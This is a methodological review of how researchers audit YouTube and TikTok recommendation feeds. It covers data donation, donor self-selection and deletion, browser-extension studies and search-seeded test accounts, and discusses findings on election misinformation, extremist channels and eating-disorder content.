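Among the people in Keusch and colleagues' study who gave a reason for refusing, 24% wanted to protect their privacy, 20% feared misuse of the data and about 14% expected technical problems. Technical problems were the main obstacle for those who agreed but then failed to donate. Donors had to request two files from Facebook, download them, add a four-character code to each file name and upload them to another website. Of the 41 people who explained why they hadn't donated, 83% reported trouble with some part of this process. Thirty-eight files arrived but could not be matched to anyone.

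According to the study's abstract, around a third of the participants who were willing to donate did so successfully, and *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure. By the study's own counts, however, the share was 48% of the willing, or 38% of the 913 participants who reached the request.

Trust was the most consistent predictor. For each extra point of trust in university researchers on an 11-point scale, people were 1 percentage point more likely to be willing and, if willing, 2 percentage points more likely to finish. Trust in Facebook had no clear relation to willingness, but willing people were 3 percentage points more likely to finish for each point less they trusted it. Keusch and colleagues suggest that sceptics persevered because they wanted to find out what Facebook knew about them.

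An audit that relies on such donors would over-represent people who distrust the platform. It would exaggerate the harm if their feeds are worse than other users' feeds, but they might just as well use the platform more cautiously and see less of what the audit counts. The study did not measure either possibility. The researchers requested two files, which held login times and the topics Facebook predicted would interest the user, and used them to study donation itself.

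Women were 7 percentage points less likely than men to say they were willing to share data. In Berke and colleagues' American experiment with purchase data, women were more likely to share. In the German study, age, education, general privacy concerns and how often people used Facebook predicted neither willingness nor success.

*The blind spot in data donations* (2024) is a Dutch study of who is unwilling to donate, with 289 participants from a sampling frame of 1,178. It found that age and confidence with digital tools and algorithms were related to donating, while privacy and trust were not. It concludes that people hold back because they lack the skills, rather than because they are worried. The two studies agree about the technical obstacles but differ on trust. That difference may be due only to sample size, since effects of one or two percentage points per scale point are hard to detect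 with a few hundred people.

Users' skill could affect what an audit finds. Someone who understands how a recommender works may skip unwanted videos faster or use the "not interested" button, and so get a feed that suits them better. If so, an audit of confident users would understate how many unwanted videos less confident users see. This too is conjecture, because the Dutch study related donating to people's survey answers rather than to what their feeds contained.

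Other studies disagree about who donates, so an auditor can't assume a standard donor profile and correct for it. *How Representative Are Data Donations* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Ernesto de León, whose team invited about 4,600 members of a Dutch probability sample, which is drawn at random from the population. The 500 or so who donated were older, better educated, more skilled with digital tools and more trusting of science than the rest. They were also less left-leaning, although an earlier abstract by De León, Votta and colleagues, *Increasing Data Donation Compliance*, describes a broad consensus that people on the political right are more reluctant to donate. Bruns also reports that participants in a Danish study of donated YouTube data were somewhat older than the population, whereas donors in other studies were younger.

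The rates vary as well, and Keusch and colleagues regard theirs as an upper bound. All their participants belonged to a panel whose members had already let researchers install tracking software on a device. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) put the usual rate at no more than 25% when researchers ask for data at the end of a survey. *Data donation as a method to measure physical activity in older adults* reports that 29% of a Dutch probability panel of people aged 50 and over were willing to donate, 17% started and 12% donated. Those were health data from phones, so the figures are only loosely comparable with rates for feeds.

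### What donors delete, and whether they return

In *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, Wedel and Ohme (2026) report a study, first described in a 2025 working paper, that followed people through two rounds of data donation. They recruited German internet users from a commercial panel, with extra people aged 18 to 27, and asked them to donate data from any of four platforms they used. Participants received €5 for their first donation and €3 for each further one. In the first round, in August and September 2024, 297 of 2,318 eligible people (12.8%) donated data from at least one platform. In the second, about six months later, 162 of 1,159 (14.0%) did.

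| Platform | Users in first round | Donated, first round | Donated, second round | First-round donors who did not donate for it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,815 | 7.7% | 10.6% | 71% |
| Instagram | 1,585 | 8.2% | 9.9% | 74% |
| Facebook | 1,520 | 6.8% | 4.8% | 86% |
| TikTok | 845 | 5.8% | 7.2% | 84% |

Facebook's second-round figures are unreliable because the company changed the format of its files during the study, and the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of them. TikTok users were the least likely to donate in the first round. Zhao and colleagues describe a related study of the same four platforms that also found TikTok users less likely to complete a donation. Differences between platforms may therefore partly reflect differences in who donates on each one.

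In the first round, 40 of the 297 donors (13%) chose to delete entries before sending their data, as did 17 of 162 (10%) in the second. They tended to remove entries that reveal something at a glance, such as searches, comments and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted anything from a TikTok watch history. Wedel and Ohme think this is because each entry is only a time and a link, which don't show what the video was about.

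This is good news for an audit of what TikTok showed people, but it rests on 74 TikTok donations over the two rounds. If 4% of donors were inclined to prune their watch history, a sample of 74 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Wedel and Ohme also counted a donation as successful only if it contained a watch history, so anyone who removed the whole list would have been missing from the count, not recorded as having deleted data. Someone uneasy about one platform can also leave it out. Wedel and Ohme cite earlier research suggesting that people make privacy decisions mainly when choosing platforms, and that some donors overlook the delete function.

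Deleted searches are a problem when an auditor wants to know whether the recommender or the user first brought a topic into the feed. Suppose a donor searched for betting tips, watched the betting videos that followed and then deleted the searches before donating. The remaining record would look like that of someone whose feed turned to betting unprompted. The auditor would wrongly attribute the change to the recommender, even though the list of videos is complete.

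People who deleted entries removed, on average, about 80% of the entries in the affected parts of a Facebook file, 43–50% for TikTok and 15–26% for YouTube. They were younger than other donors, with an average age of 31 compared with 38. Wedel and Ohme found no significant differences in gender, education or political position, but with so few deleters, only a large difference would have shown up.

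Of the first-round donors, 68% did not donate in the second round. Half of all participants had left the panel study by then, so much of this loss is ordinary survey drop-out rather than a reaction to donating. Younger people were more likely to leave, and the share of participants aged 18 to 27 fell from 34% to 24%. New donors made up 42% of those who donated in the second round.

The two samples of donors therefore consist largely of different people. Only eight donors gave TikTok data in both rounds, too few to track how individual users' feeds changed. The slightly higher donation rate in the second round may mean that people had grown used to the procedure, as Wedel and Ohme suggest, or that less cooperative people had dropped out. Either could also explain the fall in deletions. About a fifth of those who donated in only one round deleted something, but only three people deleted something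 in both.

### Browser extensions and feeds on phones

Volunteers who use a browser extension don't have to request a file of their data, but they do have to keep the extension installed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an extension to change the order and selection of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. It tested whether other ranking algorithms would reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties.

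More than 255,000 people started the screening survey. To pass, they had to be on a laptop or desktop computer with Chrome open, use at least one of the three platforms, do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and be interested in installing an extension. About 36% passed, and fewer than one in five of those, 17,095 people, installed the extension. The final sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, which is 55% of the installers and 3.7% of those who started screening.

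The researchers suspect that many people uninstalled the software immediately because they had misunderstood when they would be paid. Retention also varied by recruitment company. Among the four companies that supplied the most people, the share who stayed a week after installing ranged from 44% to 69%. Participants continued to drop out after the first week, with 16,823 people answering the survey at sign-up and 3,739 answering the last one.

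These losses seem to have done little damage to the experiment. People with altered feeds completed the later surveys at the same rate as people with unaltered ones, and the estimated effect on polarization barely changed when the researchers required two days or two weeks of use instead of one. But equal retention does not make the volunteers typical. In the final sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, 43% had a degree, and just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. In the screening text, the researchers said they were from UC Berkeley and were trying to improve the user experience. That may have appealed more to people who were unhappy with their feeds, though there is no way to check this from the study.

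The extension could not work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place, as Stray and colleagues note. It recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of active use a day across the three platforms. Half the participants reported 90 minutes, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because people estimate their own use badly and would have counted other platforms too. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the extension captured a small part of what even these fairly heavy desktop users saw.

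When people watch a feed mainly on phones, as they do TikTok's, a study that uses a browser extension leaves out everyone who uses only the app and misses the app viewing of everyone else. If such a study finds little harm, the feed could be harmless or the harmful viewing could be happening on phones, while a finding of much harm could come from an unusual group who watch TikTok in a browser.

Export files avoid the second problem because they cover an account's activity on every device, but they don't fully avoid the first. Keusch and colleagues required a desktop or laptop for the donation, so people who owned only a phone could not take part. Some of the 179 people who left before learning what the task was may have left because they had only a phone.

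### Survey traits and feeds

Researchers can easily compare people who donate their feeds with people who refuse on age, trust, skill and frequency of use, because a survey can ask both groups about them. But the bias in an audit depends on whether people who see more of a topic are more likely to take part, and researchers don't have the feeds of those who refuse. Keusch (2024), in slides for the US National Academies, noted that few studies had assessed nonparticipation bias of any kind.

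The available comparisons of donors and non-donors can settle little. Keusch and colleagues found that the two groups reported using Facebook equally often, which is reassuring for a study of how often people use Facebook but is no evidence about what they saw there. If one person who opens the app every morning sees vaccine conspiracies, another sees gardening tips, and the first is twice as likely to donate, a comparison of frequency will not detect the difference. The researchers call for work on other measures, such as engagement with particular topics.

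De León's Dutch study comes closest to an exception. According to Bruns's notes, it compared donors with the full probability sample on social media use, search engine use, news reading and online shopping. The relations between these behaviours and people's traits were often similar in both groups, though some changed direction. The talk's conclusion was that donation studies are more defensible than critics had assumed.

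That conclusion is about relations between variables, but many audits report a level, such as the percentage of a feed that is about self-harm. A sample can accurately estimate such relations, or changes over time, and still give the wrong level. Search engine use is also a much broader measure than what someone searched for on TikTok.

Keusch and colleagues' panel members had tracking software on their devices that recorded them whether or not they donated. The researchers left those records out of their paper, which was about the donation process, but such records would allow a comparison of the web pages that donors and non-donors visited. They would be less useful for phone apps, because tracking software typically logs that someone opened TikTok but not which videos it showed them.

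## What audits of volunteers' own accounts found

In 2019 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected stories from people who regretted videos that YouTube had recommended to them. Volunteers in two later studies used a browser extension called RegretsReporter. In the 2021 study, they reported videos they regretted. In the 2022 study, 22,722 people shared records of the videos YouTube recommended to them, 567,880,195 in total, or about 25,000 per person.

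A report in the 2021 study is good evidence that a real person came across a certain video on YouTube and wished they hadn't. Enough reports can also reveal kinds of unwanted video that researchers would not have thought to look for. But reports can't provide a rate, because someone who sees 200 harmless videos and one bad one reports only the bad one. The number of reports is a product of three things:

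reports = videos seen × share regretted × share of regretted videos reported

If volunteers in one country send in twice as many reports per person as volunteers in another, YouTube may be showing them worse videos. They may also just watch twice as much, or be more willing to complain.

Percentages among the reports have the same weakness. Suppose 70% of the reported videos had reached people through a recommendation. YouTube attributes 70% of all watch time to recommendations, so a recommended video might be no more likely to be reported than any other video.

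The 2022 data include the recommendations that nobody complained about, so Mozilla could calculate rates for its volunteers. Mozilla used the data in a randomised test of the feedback tools that YouTube says let people shape their recommendations. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are the least affected by self-selection.

The size of a control's effect may still differ for other users, because people who join a project about regretted videos probably get more of those videos than most users do. A control that halves the number of regretted videos would then remove more of them from a volunteer's recommendations than from a typical user's.

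Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 of the participants, equal to about 12% of those who donated data, on whether they felt in control of their recommendations. Their answers can't be generalized to all YouTube users, because someone who is happy with YouTube has little reason to install RegretsReporter and perhaps even less to fill in a questionnaire.

### Videos about election fraud

A volunteer's ordinary viewing mixes the recommender's choices with the volunteer's own. In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by telling people what to click. They recruited a convenience sample of 361 American YouTube users through Facebook advertisements between 29 October and 8 December 2020. Each person opened a starting video that the researchers had picked at random from 15 political and nine non-political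 ones, then clicked through 20 recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the second in the list.

Participants did all this while logged in to their own accounts, so YouTube could still use the data it had on them. An extension recorded the recommendations on each page, about 410 per person. Afterwards, participants said how worried they were about various kinds of election fraud.

YouTube recommended about four videos on the fraud topic (roughly 0.9% of all recommendations) to the people least worried about fraudulent ballots, and about 12 (roughly 2.9%) to the most worried. As a check, Bisbee and colleagues looked at videos about Among Us, a game whose popularity on YouTube rose and fell at about the same time. Sceptics of the election got no more of those than anyone else.

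A computer model assigned videos to the fraud topic by the words in their titles, descriptions and tags, not by whether they supported the fraud claims. People who labelled a subset by hand found 82 videos in the topic that endorsed Donald Trump's claims, 84 that reported them neutrally and 123 that refuted them. Even the most worried tenth of participants got more refutations than endorsements. However, the labelling took place in 2021, after YouTube had removed thousands of videos about election fraud, so some endorsements were probably already gone.

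The gap between sceptics and others can come from anything they had done on YouTube before the task, but not from what they chose during it, because the researchers fixed the clicks. Bisbee and colleagues tried to rule out this earlier activity as the explanation with the watch histories of 153 participants. The gap persisted when they controlled for the average political leaning of the videos each person had watched, and they concluded that the algorithm was responding to more than past behaviour.

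That conclusion is too strong. Two conservatives can have the same average leaning even if one has watched 20 videos about voting machines and the other has watched none. The researchers also did not control for searches or, as they acknowledge, for subscriptions. The link between worry and fraud recommendations was stronger among people with longer watch histories, which suggests that past behaviour mattered a good deal.

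Most participants were Democrats, and the sample was younger and better educated than the country. Bisbee and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures to judge how much misinformation YouTube was showing. They also call their estimate a likely lower bound, because the sample had few conservatives. That reasoning holds for the average number of fraud videos per user, which more sceptics would have raised. Having few sceptics also makes the estimated gap between sceptics and others less precise, but that gap is too small only if the sceptics who stayed away had more fraud videos in their recommendations than those who joined. This is possible, since committed sceptics may well distrust a university's browser extension, but the study has no evidence of it.

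About two years after the election, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, tested how well YouTube was enforcing its rules against election misinformation. For nine days, 99 volunteers ran an extension that used YouTube in two windows at once, one signed in to the volunteer's account and the other in incognito mode as an unpersonalised comparison. The extension ran 88 searches about the election. It also played 45 videos over the nine days, each followed by the next five that YouTube queued up, which the researchers call an up-next trail. A third of the videos supported false claims about the election, a third opposed them and a third were neutral.

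Search results barely differed between the two windows. For 84 of the 88 searches, the results leaned towards videos that opposed the false claims. Searches that mentioned fraud returned more debunking videos than neutral searches such as "presidential election 2020". Democrats, Republicans and independents got much the same results.

The up-next trails were highly personalised, but the signed-in ones contained no more misinformation than the incognito ones (p = 0.53). The starting video made more difference. Trails that began with a video supporting the fraud claims contained more misinformation than trails that began with a neutral one, and debunking videos led mostly to neutral and other debunking videos.

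Juneja and colleagues report that steps from one supporting video to another made up less than 2% of all steps. Most steps began at a neutral or irrelevant video, however, so this figure understates how often one supporting video led to another. By their figures, when a trail started with a supporting video, the next video was also supporting still only about 2% of the time for Democrats, 4% for Republicans and 8% for independents.

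Different comparisons may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether a person's history affects how much election misinformation YouTube recommends. Bisbee and colleagues compared sceptics with other people, while Juneja and colleagues compared each person's account with no account and then averaged the differences. If history added two fraud videos for every sceptic and took away two for everyone else, a group with equal numbers of each would show no average effect. Juneja and colleagues found a hint of this pattern, since Republicans got more misinformation than Democrats in trails that began with a neutral video. YouTube had also had two more years to remove videos by the time of their study.

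Selection probably makes the low rates in the later study more convincing. The researchers accepted only people who used YouTube often and had used it for news about the 2020 election. If such people get more election misinformation than the average user, the average user's rate would be lower still. But the 45 starting videos were among the most viewed on the subject, and the researchers note that YouTube may have cleaned up the recommendations around those videos. The researchers also relied on deleting the extension's activity from each account every three days to keep one set of videos from affecting the next. They checked only a few examples to confirm that deletion worked.

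### The audience for extremist channels

Bisbee's and Juneja's teams chose what their volunteers watched, so neither could measure how often people come across such videos in everyday use. Chen and colleagues let people watch as usual and recruited them from a better pool, a survey of 4,000 Americans by the polling firm YouGov. The survey included a nationally representative group of 2,000, another 1,000 who had expressed high racial or gender resentment in 2018, and 1,000 frequent YouTube users. All respondents with a suitable browser could install the extension for extra pay.

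In the representative group, 778 people (39%) installed the extension, as did 306 (31%) of the frequent users. Only 97 (10%) of the resentful group installed it, although the researchers had added this group because its members were the most likely to watch extremist channels. The researchers weighted the full sample of 4,000 to match American adults, but this did not correct for the loss of people who didn't install the extension. After weighting, Republicans were 31% of the people surveyed and 20% of those with the extension.

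This suggests that the study somewhat understates how many Americans watched extremist channels. It found that 6% of participants watched at least one video from such a channel in the second half of 2020. It also found that 15% watched at least one from what the researchers call alternative channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. This category is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel accounted for more than a fifth of the viewing time in it.

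In the sample of 1,181, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative ones. Since 0.6% is about seven people, a handful more or fewer of them could have changed the total considerably. Even if an audit the size of Juneja and colleagues' chose its 99 participants at random, it would include none of these heavy viewers of extremist channels about 55% of the time. It would then find almost no extremist viewing, whereas a sample that happened to include one or more of them would find a great deal.

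Most of this viewing came from subscribers. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels, and those who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels. Non-subscribers who came across an extremist video spent an average of 0.04 minutes (two to three seconds) a week on such videos.

The finding that only 3% of participants followed a recommendation into this material without already subscribing depends on how Chen and colleagues counted. They applied four conditions one after another:

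| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions treat a subscription as proof that the viewer already wanted the videos, but people often subscribe to a channel because YouTube once recommended it. Anyone who found an extremist channel this way in 2018 and subscribed would count in 2020 as someone who sought it out. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility, since they have no data from before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote fewer borderline videos.

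The study's title also gives a prominent role to links from other websites. About 47% of views of extremist videos and 52% of views of alternative ones came directly after a page outside YouTube, compared with about 41–42% for mainstream news channels and for everything else. The difference was clearer in the kind of site people came from. Small social networks with loose moderation, such as Gab and 4chan, preceded 9% of views of extremist videos.

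Bisbee and colleagues found that sceptics got eight more fraud videos in 410 recommendations, while Chen and colleagues found that recommendations seldom took newcomers to extremist channels. Both can be true if the recommender mostly gives people more of what they already watch, so the results fit together better than the two teams' headlines suggest. Bisbee and colleagues describe their effect as small compared with the viewer demand that Chen and colleagues measured.

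### What TikTok donations reveal about past behaviour

Researchers have used donated TikTok files to estimate how much of a feed results from the user's earlier activity. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, by Zannettou and colleagues, covers 9.2 million video views by 347 donors between July 2020 and February 2022. The researchers advertised to Americans and paid up to $20, but just over half the donors who said where they lived were in Africa, and 91% were 34 or younger. The researchers suspect that the money was worth more to people in Africa.

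The donors' average viewing rose from 107 videos a day to more than 200 over their first 80 days of use. Every donor was still using TikTok when the study recruited them, so the data exclude people who tried it, lost interest and left. The increase therefore applies only to people who stayed, and does not by itself show that the feed became better at holding people's attention.

The researchers expected people to watch a growing share of videos to the end if TikTok was getting better at guessing what they liked. For videos from accounts the donors didn't follow, that share stayed at 44–46% over 120 days, while the share they liked doubled from 6% to 12%. Either the feed improved in a way that finishing a video doesn't capture, or people got into the habit of tapping the like button.

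Vombatkere and colleagues measured personalisation more directly in the first 1,000 videos of 220 of these donors. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the previous 50, or coming from a creator the user already followed. A little over half of the videos qualified.

Some would have qualified by chance, because popular hashtags turn up everywhere. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the videos between users and applied the same conditions, and 20% still qualified. The lower end of their 30–50% estimate comes from subtracting the 20% from about 50%. A slightly better correction assumes that chance matches occur only among the videos that were not personalised. If x is the personalised share, then

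x + 0.2 × (1 − x) = 0.5

which gives x = 37.5%. The true figure could also be higher, because TikTok can choose a video for someone on grounds that leave no trace in a hashtag or a creator's name. Searches are one such ground, and none of the seven conditions uses them.

The study also concluded that likes and follows influence personalisation most. In the quarter of donors with the most personalised feeds, people liked 14% of videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. Accounts they followed supplied 30% of the videos they saw, compared with 2%. But likes and follows are among the conditions that define a personalised video. Some of the association therefore comes from the definition, because a user who likes everything will have more videos that match an earlier like, even if TikTok ignores likes.

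These feeds are now more than four years old. In 2025, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared them with the feeds of new test accounts. Vombatkere and colleagues had found that personalisation stayed fairly constant after the first 100 videos. The 2025 accounts that liked videos got a broad mix at first, and a strongly personalised feed only after around 1,000 videos, where the donors' sequences stop. It isn't clear whether the results differ because TikTok changed or because of the method. The test accounts used TikTok's website, which may not have taken their likes into account.

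Averages over all topics can hide large differences on a sensitive one. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. According to the results quoted in the newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting. They also contained more "toxic" videos, which promote the disorders.

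The comparison supports the claim that TikTok delivered more of these videos to the participants who were ill. It does not prove the newsletter's claim that algorithms "specifically target" vulnerable young women. An eating disorder can make a person search for diets and linger on pictures of thin bodies, and the feed would respond as it does to any other interest. A feed that responds this way could still make someone's illness worse. To find out whether the feed contributed to the illness, researchers would need to know whether the illness or the videos came first.

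Recruitment could have widened the gap if patients troubled by their feeds were more eager to join a study of TikTok and eating disorders, or narrowed it if some were ashamed to hand over theirs. The 335% increase is also hard to interpret without a starting level, since it would take a feed from 1% dieting videos to about 4%, or from 5% to about 22%.

Few other studies have looked at what TikTok delivers to people with these illnesses. According to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, researchers have mostly analysed the content of selected videos. Members of Griffiths's team have since begun a University of Melbourne project, *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders*. They plan to examine changes over time, which may help clarify the order of events.

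### A volunteer's earlier searches

Most of these studies do not establish what volunteers had searched for before the study began. For example, a volunteer might have searched TikTok for fasting tips in March and have a feed in May that is 10% dieting videos. The earlier search can matter in three ways, each of which affects the conclusions differently.

The search may have caused the recommendations, since TikTok lists searches among the signals it uses. The 10% is still a correct record of this person's feed, and an auditor who wants the average over all users should include it unchanged. It would be a mistake, though, to present the feed as a case of TikTok introducing dieting to someone who hadn't asked for it. People who search for a topic also may not want the recommendations that follow. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*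 describes interviews in which some people said that dieting and fitness advertisements "bombarded" them after they had engaged with material about eating disorders.

Alternatively, the search may only reflect an interest that would have shaped the feed anyway. Someone who wants to lose weight watches dieting videos for longer, and TikTok detects that with or without a search. An auditor who compares people who searched with people who didn't would then attribute the effect of the interest to the search. Excluding everyone who had searched, in the hope of seeing an unprompted feed, removes the people most interested in the topic and makes the average too low.

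Finally, the person may have volunteered because of the search or the worry behind it. The sample then contains too many people who searched, and it can also show a false relationship between searching and feeds. For example, suppose that of 100,000 users, 20% have searched for a topic, 20% have a feed full of it, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that 10% of users join the audit if at least one of these applies to them, and 1% join if neither does.

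| | Users | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, feed full of the topic | 4,000 | 400 |
| Searched, ordinary feed | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Did not search, feed full of the topic | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Did not search, ordinary feed | 64,000 | 640 |

Among all users who never searched for the topic, 20% have a feed full of it. Among volunteers who never searched, the figure is 71% (1,600 out of 2,240), while among volunteers who did search, it is still 20%. The difference arises because people who had not searched mostly joined the audit when something was wrong with their feed. The auditor would wrongly conclude that, among users as a whole, the platform pushes the topic on people who never asked for it, and even that searching protects people from it.

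In practice, searching and feeds are related, so the distortion would be less clear-cut. Still, an auditor can't settle the matter just by asking volunteers whether they had searched. The auditor also needs some idea of why they joined.

The studies differ in how much they recorded about searches:

| Study | When the data come from | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues | October to December 2020 | Not in the analysis; 153 people gave watch histories |
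| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Search pages visited during the study, none from before |
| Juneja and colleagues | About two years after the 2020 election | 88 searches by the extension; volunteers' own histories not examined |
| Zannettou and colleagues | July 2020 to February 2022 | 13,282 searches from 332 donors |
| Vombatkere and colleagues | Same donations | Available, but not used to label videos |
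| Griffiths and colleagues | One month, published in 2024 | Analysed the videos delivered and the users' likes |

Mozilla describes its 2022 dataset as the videos that YouTube recommended to its volunteers, and makes no mention of their searches.

If sceptics got more fraud videos because of their earlier searches, that would matter for Bisbee and colleagues' further claim that the algorithm went beyond people's past behaviour, but not for their main question, which was whether sceptics got more of these videos at all. Chen and colleagues found that YouTube's search page was a less common route to alternative and extremist videos than to other videos, so searches during the study are less likely to explain their results. But people could have found and subscribed to the channels through a search years before.

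The dates in the table also limit the findings, particularly for YouTube. Its recommender and its rules on election videos have changed since 2020, so none of these studies can show how its recommendations work now. Newer donation projects have contributed little on the same questions. The German donations of 2024 and 2025 were used to study who donates and what they delete, and the French and Berlin projects were still asking for data in the autumn of 2026. *Blurring the Boundaries*, however, returns to users' feeds on TikTok to examine whether people who get videos about recovery from an eating disorder also get videos that promote the disorder.

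The data donated to Zannettou and colleagues could already support a better test of how searches affect the feed. TikTok's files give the time of every search and every view, so a researcher could compare how common a topic was in each donor's feed in the week before a first search and the week after. Comparing each donor only with themselves would remove fixed differences between people who search and people who don't. It would not separate the effect of the search from that of a sudden change of interest. Someone who learns they have diabetes may start searching for diets and lingering on dieting videos the same evening. Replay accounts are one way to separate these effects, because they can repeat a real person's recorded viewing without the search.

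## What new and search-seeded test accounts found

Researchers know every search a test account has made, because they ran the searches themselves. They also know which videos the account watched and for how long. They don't know how many real users, if any, have a similar history. Auditors have mostly started with an account that has no history, or with one that has searched for a topic and watched the results.

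### Accounts with no history

In June 2026 Kapwing, which sells online video-editing software, looked at the videos TikTok showed to new accounts and classed 59% as low-quality AI-generated material. Kapwing's products include AI tools, and a striking figure about AI video publicizes the company to potential buyers of those tools. This doesn't make the count wrong, but the definition of "low-quality" matters more here than in a study by someone with nothing to sell, because a broad definition gives a more quotable figure.

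Even a careful count describes only the feed of someone whose tastes TikTok has had no chance to learn. A person who has used the app for three years and skips AI videos immediately may get very few of them, while one who watches them to the end may get more than 59%. If 1% of the accounts in use on a given day were new, their feeds would contribute about 0.6 percentage points to the average share of AI videos per user. Depending on the feeds of the other 99%, that average could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%.

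The default feed is still worth measuring because it is the first thing many new users see and gives auditors a baseline. The DCU Anti-Bullying Centre (2024) at Dublin City University used it as a baseline in a study of ten accounts on ten blank smartphones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. On each platform, researchers used two accounts posing as boys of 16 and 18 to look for gym, sports and gaming videos, and two more to look for the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist creators such as Andrew Tate. They used the fifth account as a control, without looking for anything in particular.

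The difference between the feeds of a search-seeded account and a control account estimates the effect of the searches. But with only one account of each kind per platform, a chance difference between the two can be mistaken for an effect. The control also can't stay free of signals for long, because it has to leave each video on screen for some length of time, and TikTok uses that time as a signal too.

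### One recipe, four topics

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts to test whether the feed moves users towards or away from divisive topics. Each account had one of four topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics), and nearly all also had a stance for or against. Cooking was the harmless comparison topic. The accounts used TikTok's website through American internet addresses, and all posed as users aged 18 to 24.

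To seed an account, the software picked a random phrase from a list, such as "proof earth is flat", searched for it and took the first 51 results. The language model GPT-4.1 classified each video by whether it matched the account's topic and stance, based on the video's description and audio transcript. The account watched each matching video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. The software searched more phrases if necessary until the account had done this with 25 videos, all within one day.

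After waiting a day, the account scrolled the For You page for up to an hour a day over 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked any video that fitted its topic and stance, as well as any cooking video. It skipped the rest after a second or two.

In September 2025, Pecher and colleagues ran 32 accounts, eight for each divisive topic. During seeding, each account watched only videos on its topic, and it saw cooking videos only if the feed later offered them. The daily averages in the table assume that every account ran for the full 15 days.

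| Topic | Videos on the topic in the feeds of all eight accounts | Per account per day | Count in the paper's appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 | 121 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | 472 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | 3,010 |

The paper does not explain why the appendix has lower counts. The appendix may count a video once when several accounts received it. By its figures, videos on an account's topic made up about 39% of the feed for politics, 5% for flat earth, 1% for vaccines and less than 0.1% for climate change. On either set of figures, the same procedure gave political accounts several hundred times as many videos on their topic as it gave climate accounts on theirs.

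The feeds also developed differently over the 15 days. Political videos were common from the start and kept a steady share alongside cooking, except for dips around the third and sixth days. Flat-earth videos became more common until cooking overtook them after about five days. The vaccine accounts got a few vaccine videos early on, then mostly videos unrelated to vaccines or cooking. Cooking made up more than half of their feed only towards the end.

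The stance of the videos an account had watched also made a large difference. Accounts that had watched videos debunking the flat earth got an average of eight videos about the theory in 15 days, for or against, so nearly all of the 735 went to accounts that had watched believers. With vaccines, the pattern was reversed. Accounts that had watched, liked and bookmarked 25 anti-vaccine videos got an average of two videos about vaccines in the whole period. Accounts that had watched pro-vaccine videos got more anti-vaccine videos than they did.

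Pecher and colleagues describe the results for climate change, vaccines and flat earth as a neutralising effect, and see signs that TikTok suppresses these topics. They considered whether TikTok simply has fewer videos about them. The ten most common hashtags in each topic's seed videos had a combined popularity of 178 million for cooking, 31 million for US politics, 22 million for vaccines, 1.2 million for climate change and 0.6 million for flat earth. Vaccines and politics are fairly close on this measure, yet the feeds contained 40 times as many political videos as vaccine videos. Flat earth has the lowest total but came second in the feeds.

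This makes it unlikely that supply explains everything. But hashtag totals build up over years, and much of the vaccine material may date from the pandemic. If TikTok is more likely to recommend newer videos, the relevant supply in September 2025 could have been much smaller than the hashtag totals suggest.

The audit also had no unseeded accounts, so it can't show whether six climate videos for eight accounts in 15 days is more than, fewer than or about the same as unseeded accounts would have received. Accounts assigned to other topics could have served as a rough baseline, but the language model classified each account's videos only as that account's topic, cooking or "other", so climate videos shown to a flat-earth account weren't counted. The low counts probably weren't caused by the model missing relevant videos, since nearly all its mistakes in a test on 350 videos were assigning unrelated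 videos to a topic. However, the researchers found those test videos by searching, and they warn that such videos may have been easier to classify than those in a feed.

Another 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos before the 25 on their divisive topic. Soon about 70% of the videos in their feeds matched their interests, and almost all of those were about cooking. The political accounts still got a few political videos, but the others got almost nothing on their topic. After three days the researchers had these accounts search for and watch 25 more videos on the divisive topic, but their feeds changed little.

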